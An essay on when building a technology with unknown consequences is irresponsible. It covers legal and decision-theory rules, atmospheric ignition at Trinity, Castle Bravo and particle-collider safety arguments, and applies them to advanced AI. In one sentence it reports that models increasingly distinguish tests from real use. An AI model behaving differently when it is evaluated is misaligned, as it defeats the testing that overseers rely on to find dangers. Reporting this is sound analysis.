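# Building advanced AI without understanding its consequences: when it is irresponsible, and how to weigh the best case against the worst

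## What makes a decision irresponsible when nobody knows the outcome

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is software that can write, program, answer expert questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. The companies building it cannot fully predict what each new version will be able to do. Supporters expect large gains in medicine and science, while critics, including some who work on the technology, fear harms as severe as people losing control of the systems. Both the hopes and the fears go beyond the available evidence. People have faced the same problem with other technologies, and judges, philosophers and diplomats had developed much of the vocabulary for discussing it before modern AI existed.

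The ignorance begins with how developers make these systems. A food-delivery app lets a customer tip the driver because a programmer wrote that function. Modern AI relies instead on deep learning. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers run huge numbers of examples through layers of simple connected units, while an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections whenever the output is wrong. Nobody writes the resulting patterns by hand. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, borrows a colleague's phrase in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) and calls such systems "grown more than they are built". He compares the work to gardening, in which the gardener picks the species, the light and the trellis but cannot predict the exact shape of the plant.

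Developers learn much of what an AI system can do only after they build it. In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to a model called Claude Mythos Preview because of its skill at attacking software. According to the DeepLearning.AI article *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic had not trained the model on security tasks, and the skill arose from general training in coding, reasoning and autonomous work. The blogger Beren (2026), in *Thoughts On Claude Mythos*, suspects that targeted training produced the skill. If so, it is a poor example of an unexpected capability. The general point does not depend on this case, since Bengio and colleagues report that new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably and that tests before release do not reliably show how useful or dangerous a model will be in the world.

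### Bad outcomes and irresponsible decisions

A decision can be irresponsible even if it turns out well. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (Hansson 2004) gives the example of an engineer who must decide whether to reinforce a bridge before a single, very heavy lorry crosses it. Without reinforcement, the bridge has a 50 percent chance of collapsing. She doesn't reinforce it, and it holds. Almost nobody would say that she acted rightly. A rule that judged her decision by its outcome would also be useless as guidance, because nobody could apply it until the lorry had crossed.

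A bad outcome can also occur without a bad decision. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, a case from New York harbour, the American judge Learned Hand (1947) reviewed more than a dozen earlier rulings on barges that caused or suffered damage while the bargee, who looks after the barge, was ashore. In one, the bargee had left for the night and a storm blew up, but the court found no negligence because nobody had reason to expect danger. In another, the owner had left a barge unattended despite storm warnings, and the court did find negligence. The rulings differed because of what people knew when they left the barges.

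Ignorance is not always an excuse, though, as the barge in Hand's own case shows. The *Anna C*, loaded with flour, broke loose on 4 January 1944 and drifted against a tanker, whose propeller tore a hole near the barge's bottom. Two tugs with pumps came to help and could have kept the barge afloat, but it sank because nobody told them it was leaking. The bargee, who could have told them, had left 21 hours earlier without an honest excuse. The owner was unaware of the leak only because nobody was on board to look. Hand made the owner bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

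A company that releases an AI model without testing it is in roughly the same position as that owner. A company that tests carefully and still misses something has a better defence, although it is hard to say how good. Bengio and colleagues found that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so even careful testing may miss problems it should catch.

Blame also depends on who bears the risk. Hansson imagines a gas leak in a chemical factory. The manager can send in the only competent repairman, who will fix the leak but has a 90 percent chance of dying in an explosion. Or the manager can vent the gas, which gives each of 10,000 neighbours a one in 1,000 chance of death. Sending the repairman results in fewer expected deaths, 0.9 compared with ten, but Hansson thinks a rational person may still refuse to send him because it would be unfair to him.

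Based on cases like this, Hansson starts from each person's right not to be put in danger by others and asks what can override it. Requiring every individual's consent is too strict, since any resident could then veto every car in town. Hansson proposes that exposure is acceptable only within a fair social system of shared dangers that works to the exposed person's advantage. On that view, a builder who shows that the world gains overall must still explain why these particular people, who had no say, should be the ones exposed.

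### Learned Hand's test and its missing number

Hand tried to put the barge owner's duty into algebra. Let P be the probability that the barge breaks away, L the loss if it does, and B the burden of taking precautions. The owner owes the precaution when B is less than P multiplied by L:

B < P × L

Suppose a watchman costs $200 and the barge and cargo are worth $50,000. If the chance of losing them without a watchman is 1 percent, P × L is $500 and the owner should hire him. If the chance is a tenth of a percent, P × L is $50 and the owner need not. An owner who knows only that the chance lies somewhere between those figures can't use the test to decide. With a new technology, the range of defensible guesses can span several powers of ten, and the result then depends on which guess the user picks.

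Hand had come to see this by 1949, when he restated the equation in *Moisan v. Loftus*, a case in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit about a truck that skidded on ice. He wrote that care was the only factor anyone could ever quantify, and often not even that. Statistics for the probability, he added, were never available. He called all attempts to quantify these factors "illusory", useful at most for directing attention to whichever factor mattered in the case at hand.

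The formula has long appeared in textbooks, but scholars still disagree about how much courts use it. The judge and legal economist Richard Posner held that courts had always reasoned this way without saying so. Wright (2003), in *Hand, Posner, and the Myth of the "Hand Formula"*, counted eleven opinions in which Hand mentioned the test and found none in which it settled the question of negligence. Wright argues that judges consider the parties' rights and relationships, much as Hansson would want. People generally think it unjust to put others in substantial danger without their acceptance merely for one's own benefit, even when the expected gain is larger than the expected loss.

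Wright counts the benefits a person gives up by taking a precaution as part of its burden, B. If the only complete precaution is not to build an AI system, then B includes the value of every cure and invention the system might have produced. Nobody knows that value either, so both sides of the inequality are unknown.

### Risk, uncertainty and great uncertainty

Decision theorists classify decisions by how much the chooser knows about the outcomes. They use *risk* more narrowly than most people do, only for cases where the chooser knows the possible outcomes and the probability of each. The standard example is a throw of a fair die. Hansson thinks textbook dice and coins are nearly the only clear examples.

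A person decides under *uncertainty* when they know the possible outcomes but do not know the probabilities, or do not know them well enough. For example, someone exposed to a low dose of radiation will either develop cancer from it or not, and experts can estimate the probability. A person who fully trusts that estimate is deciding under risk, while one who thinks the experts may be wrong is deciding under uncertainty. Hansson argues that this doubt is perfectly rational, because experts have been wrong before.

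*Great uncertainty* is Hansson's term for situations in which people lack more than the probabilities. They may not know what their options are, what could follow from them, which experts to trust or how to value the results. *Great Uncertainty About Small Things* (Hansson, 2005) uses the example of nanotechnology, which is engineering at the scale of molecules. Enthusiasts predicted devices that would clear arteries and cheap solar power that would solve the energy problem. Opponents predicted implants for mind control and self-replicating machines that would replace the human race. Nobody knew whether any of these things could exist. Hansson observed that each camp saw the guesswork in the other's forecasts and played down its own.

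AI involves different degrees of uncertainty. Bengio and colleagues describe solid evidence about some harms, such as those from AI-generated media, while the evidence about harms from future capabilities comes from modelling, laboratory studies and theory. A decision to train a larger model can therefore involve uncertainty about fraud and great uncertainty about loss of control.

### Rules for choosing

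When probabilities are available, the usual rule is to pick the option with the highest *expected value*, which is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Hansson illustrates the rule's appeal with seat belts. If analysts expect 300 road deaths a year in a region with compulsory belts and 400 without, making belts compulsory will save about 100 people a year, because luck evens out over so many accidents.

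Luck does not even out in a single decision. Suppose one option carries a one in 1,000 chance of an accident that kills 50 people, and another a one in ten chance of an accident that kills one. The expected number of deaths is 0.05 for the first and 0.1 for the second, but nobody choosing between them can know which will kill fewer people. Hansson sees no compelling reason to follow expected value in such a case taken alone. Considering many similar decisions together helps up to a point, but no number of them is large enough to average out a nuclear war. Another argument for following expected value does not depend on the long run. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that anyone whose preferences meet a few conditions of consistency will choose as if maximising the expected value of something. The proof does not specify what that something is, or how low ruin should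 score on it.

The *maximin* rule chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. It does not use probabilities, so it can be applied when they are unknown, but it also gives a disaster with a one-in-a-billion chance as much weight as one with a one-in-two chance. Under great uncertainty the rule may not help at all, because nobody can list the worst outcomes with confidence, and the options tie if doing nothing could also end in ruin.

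The *precautionary principle* is a family of rules that call for protection against serious harm before anyone has proved the harm. The best-known weak version is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). In it, governments agreed not to use a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone "cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation" when there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage". This rules out one excuse for doing nothing but forbids very little. Judging whether a measure is cost-effective also requires some estimate of the harm it would prevent, which is difficult when nobody knows the outcome.

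Ten years earlier, the UN General Assembly (1982) adopted a much stronger version in its World Charter for Nature. Under the Charter, those proposing an activity likely to pose a significant danger to nature must show that the expected benefits outweigh the potential damage, and they should not proceed if they do not fully understand the potential harms. This puts the *burden of proof* on the builder, who must justify the activity before it can go ahead.

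AI developers have already acted in the spirit of the weak version. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models without proof of danger, because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. A rule like the Charter's would have required them to hold the models back. But nobody fully understands the harms of holding models back either, so a rule that strict, applied to both choices, would forbid both.

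### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that waiting for better evidence usually makes a technology much harder to change. While a technology is young, people can change it easily, but they do not yet know its effects, so they do not know what to change. By the time the effects are clear, firms, habits and other technologies have grown up around it, and change has become slow and expensive.

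Bengio and colleagues describe a similar problem, the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act early may lock in rules that do not work, and those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. Some of the entrenchment Collingridge described has already happened. At least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week by the time of Bengio and colleagues' report, and when a developer publishes a model's weights (the trained connection strengths) for anyone to download, nobody can recall them. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to reverse. Economists call the advantage of keeping a choice open until more is known "option value".

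### An even gamble

Made-up numbers show how far these rules diverge. Let the present state of the world be worth 100. Someone proposes a project that, if it succeeds, will make the world worth 200 and, if it fails, will ruin it and leave it worth 0. The odds are equal. The expected value of going ahead is

0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 0 = 100

which is exactly the value of staying put, so a person who goes by expected value has no reason to prefer either. Hand's test comes out level too. If declining is the precaution, its burden is an even chance of gaining 100, or 50, and the expected loss it prevents is an even chance of losing 100, also 50. A follower of maximin declines, and would still decline if success were 99 percent likely. So would anyone bound by the Charter, because the project's backers cannot show that the benefits outweigh the damage.

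The example is simpler than real life because it gives the odds, which makes it a case of risk. Someone who knows nothing about the odds might still assign a probability of one half to each outcome, but they would need to justify turning ignorance into a number. The example is still the simplest case of symmetric scenarios, in which a good and a bad outcome of the same action seem equally speculative and equally large. Hansson has proposed tests for whether two such scenarios really cancel out, but applying them requires facts about the project that the example's figures don't include.

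## The atomic bomb and the fear of igniting the atmosphere, 1942 to 1954

In the summer of 1942, about eight physicists met in Berkeley, California, to study how an atomic bomb might work. One of them, Edward Teller, asked what the bomb would do to the surrounding air. If its heat made nitrogen in the air react, and that reaction heated the nearby nitrogen enough to react as well, one explosion could burn off the atmosphere and kill everyone. The United States built the bomb anyway, in a secret wartime programme called the Manhattan Project, and exploded the first one in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945, in the Trinity test. The air did not ignite, and later work showed that it could not have. It is less clear whether the physicists knew this with enough confidence at the time.

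### Teller's question and the first answer

Hans Bethe, an authority on the nuclear reactions that power stars, was one of the eight. He told the story in a 1991 interview, which Horgan published in full in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* (2015). The group was already discussing a hydrogen bomb, in which the heat of an atomic bomb would ignite a vessel of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Teller reasoned that if deuterium could ignite, perhaps nitrogen could too.

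J. Robert Oppenheimer, soon to head the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, called igniting the atmosphere "a terrible possibility" and took a train to Chicago to tell his superior, Arthur Compton. According to *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024), the two men drove to Compton's holiday home on a lake in Michigan to discuss it. Compton later recalled that they concluded only further experiments could confirm that the air was safe.

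Bethe meanwhile worked on the problem and found the reaction "incredibly unlikely". He later recalled that Teller and Oppenheimer soon agreed. Teller then gave the question to Emil Konopinski, a physicist at Los Alamos, whose calculations Bethe considered much better than his own.

### How the calculation works

An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei. Teller was worried about fusion, in which light nuclei collide and form more tightly bound ones. All nuclei are positively charged and repel each other, so they fuse readily only when they collide very fast, which in a gas requires an enormous temperature. When two nitrogen nuclei fuse, they can release up to 17.7 million electron volts (MeV), a unit of energy used for single particles. The fragments strike other nuclei and keep the gas hot.

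The gas also cools, because fast nuclei pass some of their energy to electrons, which give off X-rays as they swerve past nuclei. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so their energy escapes from the hot region. The reaction can spread only if fusion supplies energy faster than radiation removes it.

Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set this out in a Los Alamos report known as LA-602, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*. In simplified form, they calculated the gain as

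gain per nucleus per second = ½ × n × σv × Q

Here n is the number of nitrogen nuclei per cubic centimetre and Q is the energy from one fusion. The term σv is the average product of the speed at which two nuclei approach each other and the "cross section", the size of the target that one nucleus presents to the other. The half is there because each fusion uses up two nuclei.

Nobody had measured the cross section for nitrogen, so the three physicists deliberately overestimated the danger wherever they were unsure. They assumed that nuclei fused whenever they touched, and that every fusion released the full 17.7 MeV.

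Even on those assumptions, the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. The physicists called the ratio of loss to gain the "safety factor". It shrank as the gas got hotter, because more collisions overcame the repulsion. At around 10 MeV, or more than 100 billion degrees, it fell to about 1.6. The air would then radiate 1.6 units of energy for every unit it gained from fusion, which is a thin margin for a calculation that relied on an unmeasured number.

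But no bomb could heat the air to anywhere near that temperature. In an article for the public, Bethe (1946) estimated that the air or water around a bomb would reach about one million degrees, because the heavy casing and firing mechanism absorb much of the heat. He calculated that even in water as hot as the centre of the sun, then estimated at about 20 million degrees, the energy released by the most likely reactions would be less than the energy lost to radiation by a factor of at least 10²⁶.

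Size was a further obstacle. The fragments from a fusion travel about 57 metres through air before they lose their energy, so a bomb would have to heat a ball of air at least that far across. LA-602 estimated that this would take the complete fission of more than a thousand tonnes of bomb material if all the energy went into the air, and it expected at most 1 percent to do so. The Trinity bomb fell short by a factor of about 100 million.

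The last page of LA-602 is more tentative. It allows for a "distant possibility" that the air might burn in some less simple way. It adds that even a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres might contaminate the atmosphere on a catastrophic scale. It calls further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

### What they knew before the test

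Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, treats the closing sentence of LA-602 as a doubt the project overrode when it went ahead with the Trinity test, and compares it with a similar line in OpenAI's report on GPT-4. But LA-602 is dated 14 August 1946, thirteen months after the test, so nobody at Trinity could have read it.

By July 1945 the physicists had Bethe's estimate from 1942 and Konopinski's fuller work, which he and Teller apparently wrote up in 1943 in a report that remains unpublished. Physicists in the early days of Los Alamos had also done a calculation that assumed the largest cross sections theory allowed and a temperature of 3 MeV. That was about 100 times the temperature they expected to need to ignite deuterium, and even further above the temperature of an atomic bomb. They found that energy losses would exceed gains by a factor of 60.

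They did not have the experiments that Compton and Oppenheimer had wanted. Wiescher and Langanke conclude that nobody could call ignition impossible without data on the reaction. Häggström's point therefore holds despite his mistake about the date, since the gap admitted in 1946 already existed in 1945. Teller made a similar admission in an October 1945 letter to the physicist Enrico Fermi. He wrote that the risk had been greater at Trinity than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because the conclusions in July had relied on longer extrapolations from known facts. But Teller wanted to build the hydrogen bomb, so he had a motive to make it look safe by comparison.

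Bethe argued in 1946 that the extrapolation was not a long one. He said physicists should be cautious about energies higher than any they have tested, but the nuclei around a bomb move at lower energies than those in ordinary laboratory experiments, where the theory had held up well. He also pointed to the stars, which contain the same elements as air and water at far higher temperatures. If those elements reacted easily, the stars would have used them up. Bethe counted this only as supporting evidence, because estimates of the temperature inside stars also came from theory.

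Later work supported him. In the early 1950s a team at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, without being told why, measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse and found that they do so less readily than assumed in LA-602. *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe* (Batzel, 1975), by the director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, described a computer simulation of a 375-megaton explosion in air. (A megaton is the energy of a million tons of TNT.) His staff made nitrogen several times more reactive than in LA-602, and the reactions still died out after adding less than 2.5 percent to the energy of the explosion. Batzel called ignition "completely impossible".

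### Compton's three in a million

In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Compton in *The American Weekly*. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, Compton had decided that the project should continue only if the chance of destroying the world was below three in a million. Horgan gives the figure as one in three million, which is nine times stricter. Buck also quoted Compton as saying that it would be better "to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind.

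If Compton really used the figure of three in a million, it is an early example of an acceptable-risk threshold, the highest probability of catastrophe at which someone would still go ahead. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so that chance of killing everyone amounts to roughly 7,000 expected deaths.

There are good reasons to doubt that anyone used the threshold. Bethe wrote in the 1970s that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton and that there had been "no chance whatever" of ignition. He also told Horgan that Compton never saw his calculations or Konopinski's, which would make Compton an unlikely source for their result. The surviving calculations also contain no probability. A safety factor of 60 means the air loses energy 60 times as fast as it gains it. To turn that into odds, someone would have had to estimate how likely the physics was to be wrong. Philosophers and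 physicists attempted this decades later, in the argument over particle colliders, but no known record shows anyone at Los Alamos doing so. The threshold is best treated as a recollection, garbled by Compton or Buck, of a decision the physicists made on other grounds.

### Who decided, and who was not asked

A very small group made the decision in 1942. According to Nautilus, Compton and Oppenheimer felt they had no option but to continue, because German scientists might be building a bomb for Hitler. For them, the worst case of stopping was Nazi rule. A follower of the maximin rule would still have stopped, because Nazi rule is less bad than the end of life on Earth. Compton ranked the two outcomes in essentially the same way in his remark to Buck. He and Oppenheimer continued because they thought Nazi rule was a real prospect and the end of life on Earth was very improbable.

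Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* recounts that by 1942 Germany had mostly given up on building an atomic bomb, largely for practical reasons. The Americans did not know this. The article also quotes a recollection that Hitler had heard about the possibility of a runaway reaction and disliked the thought of ruling over "a glowing star". No known record shows that anyone raised this possibility with Roosevelt or Truman.

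Germany surrendered in May 1945, two months before the Trinity test, which removed the original reason for haste, the fear that Hitler would get the bomb first. There were still serious reasons to hurry, because the war against Japan continued and Truman's government wanted to know whether it had a working bomb before he negotiated with Stalin.

Nobody outside the project had a say, because it was secret. Hansson's condition for exposing people to danger is that the exposure be part of a fair system of shared risks that works to their advantage. It is hard to argue that this condition was met for a farmer in Argentina who had no part in the war. It was not met near the test site either. The army gave people living downwind in New Mexico no warning, and radioactive fallout from Trinity landed on their homes and fields.

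Percy Bridgman, a Nobel laureate in physics, was one scientist who objected. In March 1946, before the US Navy's underwater bomb test, he wrote to Bethe that he was no expert in nuclear physics, but that the case for running "even the slightest risk of such a colossal catastrophe" looked very weak to an outsider. He feared more for science than for the planet, because he thought the public might turn against science if it learned that physicists had been casual about the danger.

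### Castle Bravo

Eight years later, American weapons scientists miscalculated the yield of a hydrogen bomb. They expected about six megatons from the Castle Bravo test at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands on 1 March 1954, but the bomb yielded 15. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists compares that to a thousand Hiroshima bombs in a caption to its 2025 reprint of Bethe's *1950: The Hydrogen Bomb*.

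The designers misjudged the fuel, a compound of deuterium and lithium. Natural lithium has two forms, lithium-6 and lithium-7. The designers were counting on lithium-6, which splits when a neutron strikes it and yields tritium. Tritium, like deuterium, is a heavy form of hydrogen, and the two fuse very easily. The designers treated lithium-7, which made up more than half of the lithium in the bomb, as nearly inert. But the fastest neutrons split lithium-7 too, producing tritium and a spare neutron. The extra tritium increased the amount of fusion, and the extra neutrons split more of the uranium around the fuel.

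The larger explosion and an unfavourable wind spread fallout over inhabited islands. People on Rongelap Atoll had nausea and skin that itched and burned in the two days or so before the Americans evacuated them. Skin burns and hair loss appeared about two weeks after the explosion, and many islanders later developed thyroid disease. The fallout also reached a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon No. 5*, which was outside the danger zone the Americans had declared. All 23 men aboard fell ill, and the radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died that September.

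The same community of physicists, including some of the same people, correctly concluded that the atmosphere would not ignite but was wrong about the bomb. Both calculations left out a reaction, so care alone does not explain why only one reached the right answer. Wiescher and Langanke note that LA-602, the ignition calculation, omitted the reaction in which neutrons from a bomb turn nitrogen into radioactive carbon-14. By the 1960s, weapons tests had doubled the proportion of carbon-14 in the atmosphere. The omission did not affect the conclusion about ignition, because the reaction does not sustain a fire and the bomb was too weak to start one by a factor of 100 million.

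The designers of Bravo had no such margin of safety, because they needed to predict the actual size of the explosion, not just an upper limit. Their guess about lithium-7 was wrong, and the explosion was two and a half times as large as they had predicted. An error of that size would barely have weakened the argument that a bomb would not ignite the atmosphere, but at Bikini it helped expose people to fallout whom the planners had believed to be safe.

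Physicists had given false reassurance about nuclear chain reactions before. In 1940 *Scientific American* told readers not to worry about an explosive chain reaction in uranium, because the reaction had died away in a recent French experiment. Anders Sandberg's blog post *Don’t Worry* explains that the experiment was sound but covered only uranium in its natural state, and engineers could change the conditions by slowing the neutrons or using a different material. The argument about the atmosphere was stronger because nobody was going to change the composition of the air. But the bombs could change, and in 1946 Bethe asked for a new, detailed check before any test of an improved bomb.

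### Was Trinity irresponsible?

The best defence of the test is that the physicists could explain why the air would not burn, and their explanation did not depend on getting every number right. At each uncertain step they chose assumptions that made ignition look more likely, and they still found a large safety margin at temperatures far higher than the bomb could produce. Waiting for measurements might also have taken years, since the Oak Ridge team needed a purpose-built accelerator to make them. Bethe told Horgan that as he watched the test he worried only that a part he had helped design would fail and the bomb would fizzle.

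The strongest argument against them is that when being wrong means the end of life on Earth, a sound argument from theory may not be enough, especially when the people making it have asked for experiments and not done them. Not everyone was as calm as Bethe. James Conant, a chemist who helped direct the project from Washington, was stunned by the length of the flash, and his first thought was that the atmosphere had ignited. In Advanced Science News' *Could a nuclear explosion set Earth’s atmosphere on fire?* (2024), Wiescher said that people in the early test programme "just did not know how reliable their models and assumptions were", although the models turned out to be "pretty good". Bravo also supports the critics, if only in hindsight, because it showed that experts in this same field could overlook a reaction that mattered.

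The defence is stronger on the risk of ignition alone. The air could have burned only if the physicists had been wrong by many powers of ten about how much energy a bomb releases, how hot it makes the air and how fast hot gas radiates. A missing measurement of nitrogen could not have accounted for an error that large. Their handling of the question is much harder to defend. Oppenheimer thought the danger grave enough to travel halfway across the country to tell Compton about it, but if Bethe remembered correctly, nobody ever showed Compton the calculations that resolved the question.

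## Particle colliders and how far a safety argument can be trusted, 1999 to 2008

The Manhattan Project's physicists left no estimate of the probability that a bomb would ignite the atmosphere. Half a century later, particle physicists facing a similar fear published estimates, and a long argument followed over how small the probability had to be and whether anyone should believe the estimates.

Colliders accelerate particles to nearly the speed of light and smash them together so that physicists can study the debris. In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island was about to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which collides the nuclei of gold atoms. *The Black Hole Case* (Johnson, 2009) recounts that a reader named Walter Wagner wrote to *Scientific American*, worried that RHIC might create a black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that this was not credible,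 but added that the machine might conceivably produce "strangelets", though he thought a strangelet disaster implausible too. Questions still spread through the press, and the laboratory's director asked four physicists, including Wilczek, to review the danger. The argument revived when CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, built the far more powerful Large Hadron Collider (LHC).

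### The feared events

A strangelet is a hypothetical lump of matter containing many strange quarks, which are heavier relatives of the quarks in ordinary nuclei. A stable one with a negative charge might attract nuclei and convert them, one after another, until the whole Earth was strange matter. A microscopic black hole that did not vanish at once might settle inside the Earth and slowly consume it. Vacuum decay would be worse still, because empty space may not be in its lowest possible energy state, and a violent enough collision might shift a tiny region into a lower one, creating a bubble that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

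The Brookhaven reviewers thought theory alone ruled out dangerous strangelets. The revised version of their report, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues' *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, lists what one would require. Strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, small lumps of it would have to last, their most stable form would have to carry a negative charge, and a collision of gold nuclei would have to be able to make such a lump. The reviewers considered each condition unlikely, but they conceded that physicists could not calculate the behaviour of such matter precisely, so they looked for evidence that depended less on theory.

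### Collisions in nature

Cosmic rays are fast particles from space that strike the Earth, the Moon and the stars all the time. If a collider could trigger one of these disasters, cosmic rays should have done so long ago. Jaffe and colleagues calculated that iron nuclei in cosmic rays had hit iron nuclei on the Moon's surface about 10²⁸ times over its life, at energies comparable to those of an older Brookhaven machine, and the Moon has survived. For vacuum decay, they used a 1983 estimate by Piet Hut and Martin Rees of about 10⁴⁷ comparable collisions in the part of the universe from which effects could have reached us. RHIC would add about 2 × 10¹¹.

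CERN's reviewers made the same case for the LHC. In *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) estimated that more than 3 × 10²² cosmic rays had struck the Earth with enough energy to match an LHC collision, equivalent to about 100,000 times the collider's whole planned programme.

### Where the argument needed repair

Cosmic ray collisions differ from those in a collider in how fast their products move. When a cosmic ray hits the Moon, whatever it creates keeps moving at high speed, and a fast strangelet might break up before it could do any damage. In a collider, the beams meet head-on, so their momentum largely cancels and the product may be slow enough to stay on Earth.

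In *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* (1999), Dar, De Rújula and Heinz dealt with this by considering cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Some of those collisions would leave slow strangelets, which would drift into newly forming stars and blow them up. Astronomers see only a few such explosions per galaxy in a thousand years, which limits how often dangerous strangelets can form. Other physicists then pointed out that a strangelet that decayed after a fraction of a second would never reach a star, but might last long enough to do harm at Brookhaven. Jaffe and colleagues accepted the point, but replied that such loopholes only weaken the evidence from space and do not make a dangerous strangelet any more likely.

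The case against black holes changed more drastically. In 1999 the Brookhaven reviewers calculated that gravity in RHIC's collisions was too weak to make one by a factor of at least 10²², and they expected no collider in the foreseeable future to come close. Within two years, theorists calculated that if space has extra, hidden dimensions, the LHC might make a black hole every second. A CERN panel answered in 2003 that any such black hole would evaporate almost instantly by giving off Hawking radiation. Stephen Hawking had predicted this effect in 1974, but nobody has observed it. In 2004 William Unruh, who had helped establish the theory, wrote with Ralf Schützhold that it "remains an open question" whether real black holes radiate. Unruh later said that physics would have to be very weird for them not to.

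CERN therefore needed an argument that would hold even if black holes did not evaporate. Steven Giddings and CERN's Michelangelo Mangano supplied one in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (2008). A black hole made by a cosmic ray might pass straight through the Earth, so the Earth's survival did not prove that black holes made in a collider would be safe. White dwarfs, the extremely dense remnants of dead stars, could stop it. Any black hole that could consume the Earth before the Earth's natural end would consume a white dwarf much faster. Johnson reports that Giddings and Mangano identified eight white dwarfs of the right mass, age and magnetic field, all of which had survived far longer than they could have if such black holes existed.

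Giddings and Mangano had found no risk "of any significance". Ellis and colleagues relied on this work when they concluded that there was no basis for any conceivable threat from the LHC, and CERN's scientific policy committee then declared that the evidence excluded any possibility of danger. Johnson notes that the wording became stronger at each stage. Rainer Plaga, an astrophysicist outside CERN, argued that black holes smaller than those Giddings and Mangano had considered might pass through a white dwarf. Giddings and Mangano answered another of his objections within three weeks but, by Johnson's account in 2009, had not answered this one.

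*How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) identified a subtler problem with any argument from survival, which is that people can only find themselves on a planet that has not been destroyed. Even if vacuum decay wiped out a typical region of space every 10,000 years, the survivors would see a long, safe history. For strangelets and black holes, researchers can avoid this problem by looking at other planets and old stars, whose destruction would not have killed the observers. That method fails for vacuum decay because the bubble arrives as fast as the light that would reveal it. Tegmark and Bostrom instead used the Earth's age, reasoning that if decay were frequent, most observers should find themselves on planets that formed earlier than ours. They put the annual risk from colliders below one in a trillion.

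This repair also drew objections. In *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, the Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent replied that the Earth's late formation is not evidence about dangers that strike only existing planets, such as asteroids. It is still evidence about vacuum decay, which would prevent planets from forming as well as destroy existing ones, and the extended version of Tegmark and Bostrom's paper uses the Earth's age mainly for that risk. But Kent also showed that their final figure assumed natural collisions were at least 1,000 times as dangerous as the collider's, while the Brookhaven report's most pessimistic assumptions supported a factor of only ten.

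### How small is small enough?

Kent objected mainly to what physicists were prepared to call safe. Dar and colleagues had put the chance of a catastrophe over RHIC's ten-year life below 2 × 10⁻⁸, or one in 50 million, and described this as a "safe and stringent" limit. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent (2003) multiplied that limit by the six billion people then alive. A risk at the limit would mean 120 expected deaths. He doubted that any government would have approved RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people. Alvaro de Rújula, who led the CERN group, called the multiplication "absurd".

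The Brookhaven figures were weaker. On their most cautious assumptions, the reviewers' first version allowed a risk of about one in 10,000, which they said left "a comfortable margin of error". Kent later guessed at how they had gone wrong. On those assumptions, cosmic rays had given the Moon about 10,000 times as many chances of disaster as RHIC would create. If RHIC were certain to make a dangerous strangelet, the Moon would have met about 10,000 of them and would almost certainly not have survived. But if RHIC had a one in 10,000 chance of making one, the Moon would have met only about one on average, with a 37 percent chance of meeting none. The Moon's survival therefore rules out a large risk, but not a smaller one that is still far too high. After Kent's criticism, the reviewers withdrew the reassuring phrase, tightened the limit to one in 100,000 and said that they were not trying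 to decide what risk was acceptable.

All these figures are upper limits. Kent stressed that the true risk might be zero, and that it is zero if current theory is right. He argued that an upper limit is reassuring on its own only if people would accept a risk that high. He took an acceptable level from British rules on nuclear waste, which did not tolerate more than a one in a million chance per year of killing about five people. Scaled up to the whole population, the same standard allows a chance of about 10⁻¹⁵ per year of killing everyone. When he also counted future generations, he arrived at 10⁻²². Compton's reported threshold of three in a million is more than 10¹⁶ times as high as this stricter figure.

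Kent partly accepted the objection that he had counted the experiment's risks but not its benefits. A collider might contribute in some unforeseen way to a discovery that saved a great many lives, and the chance of that need not be small compared with 10⁻¹⁵. An unforeseen discovery could also do great harm. He thought an argument from benefits might justify taking the risk, but nobody had made one, and it could not show that the risk was negligible. He was more critical of the "asteroid test", discussed by some people at Brookhaven and CERN, under which an experiment is acceptable if it is less likely than an asteroid to end the human race. Kent answered that an industry that killed 10,000 people a year could hardly defend itself by pointing out that everybody dies of something.

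### The lawsuits

Opponents of the LHC asked courts in several countries to stop it. Wagner and Luis Sancho sued in Hawaii in 2008, arguing that the US government, which had helped pay for the collider, had to assess its environmental impact first. Judge Helen Gillmor dismissed the case because American involvement was too small to give her jurisdiction, although she wrote that the debate was "of concern to more than just the physicists". According to Symmetry's *LHC lawsuit dismissed by US court* (2010), the appeal failed because Wagner had not shown a "credible threat of harm" and the US government did not control the machine.

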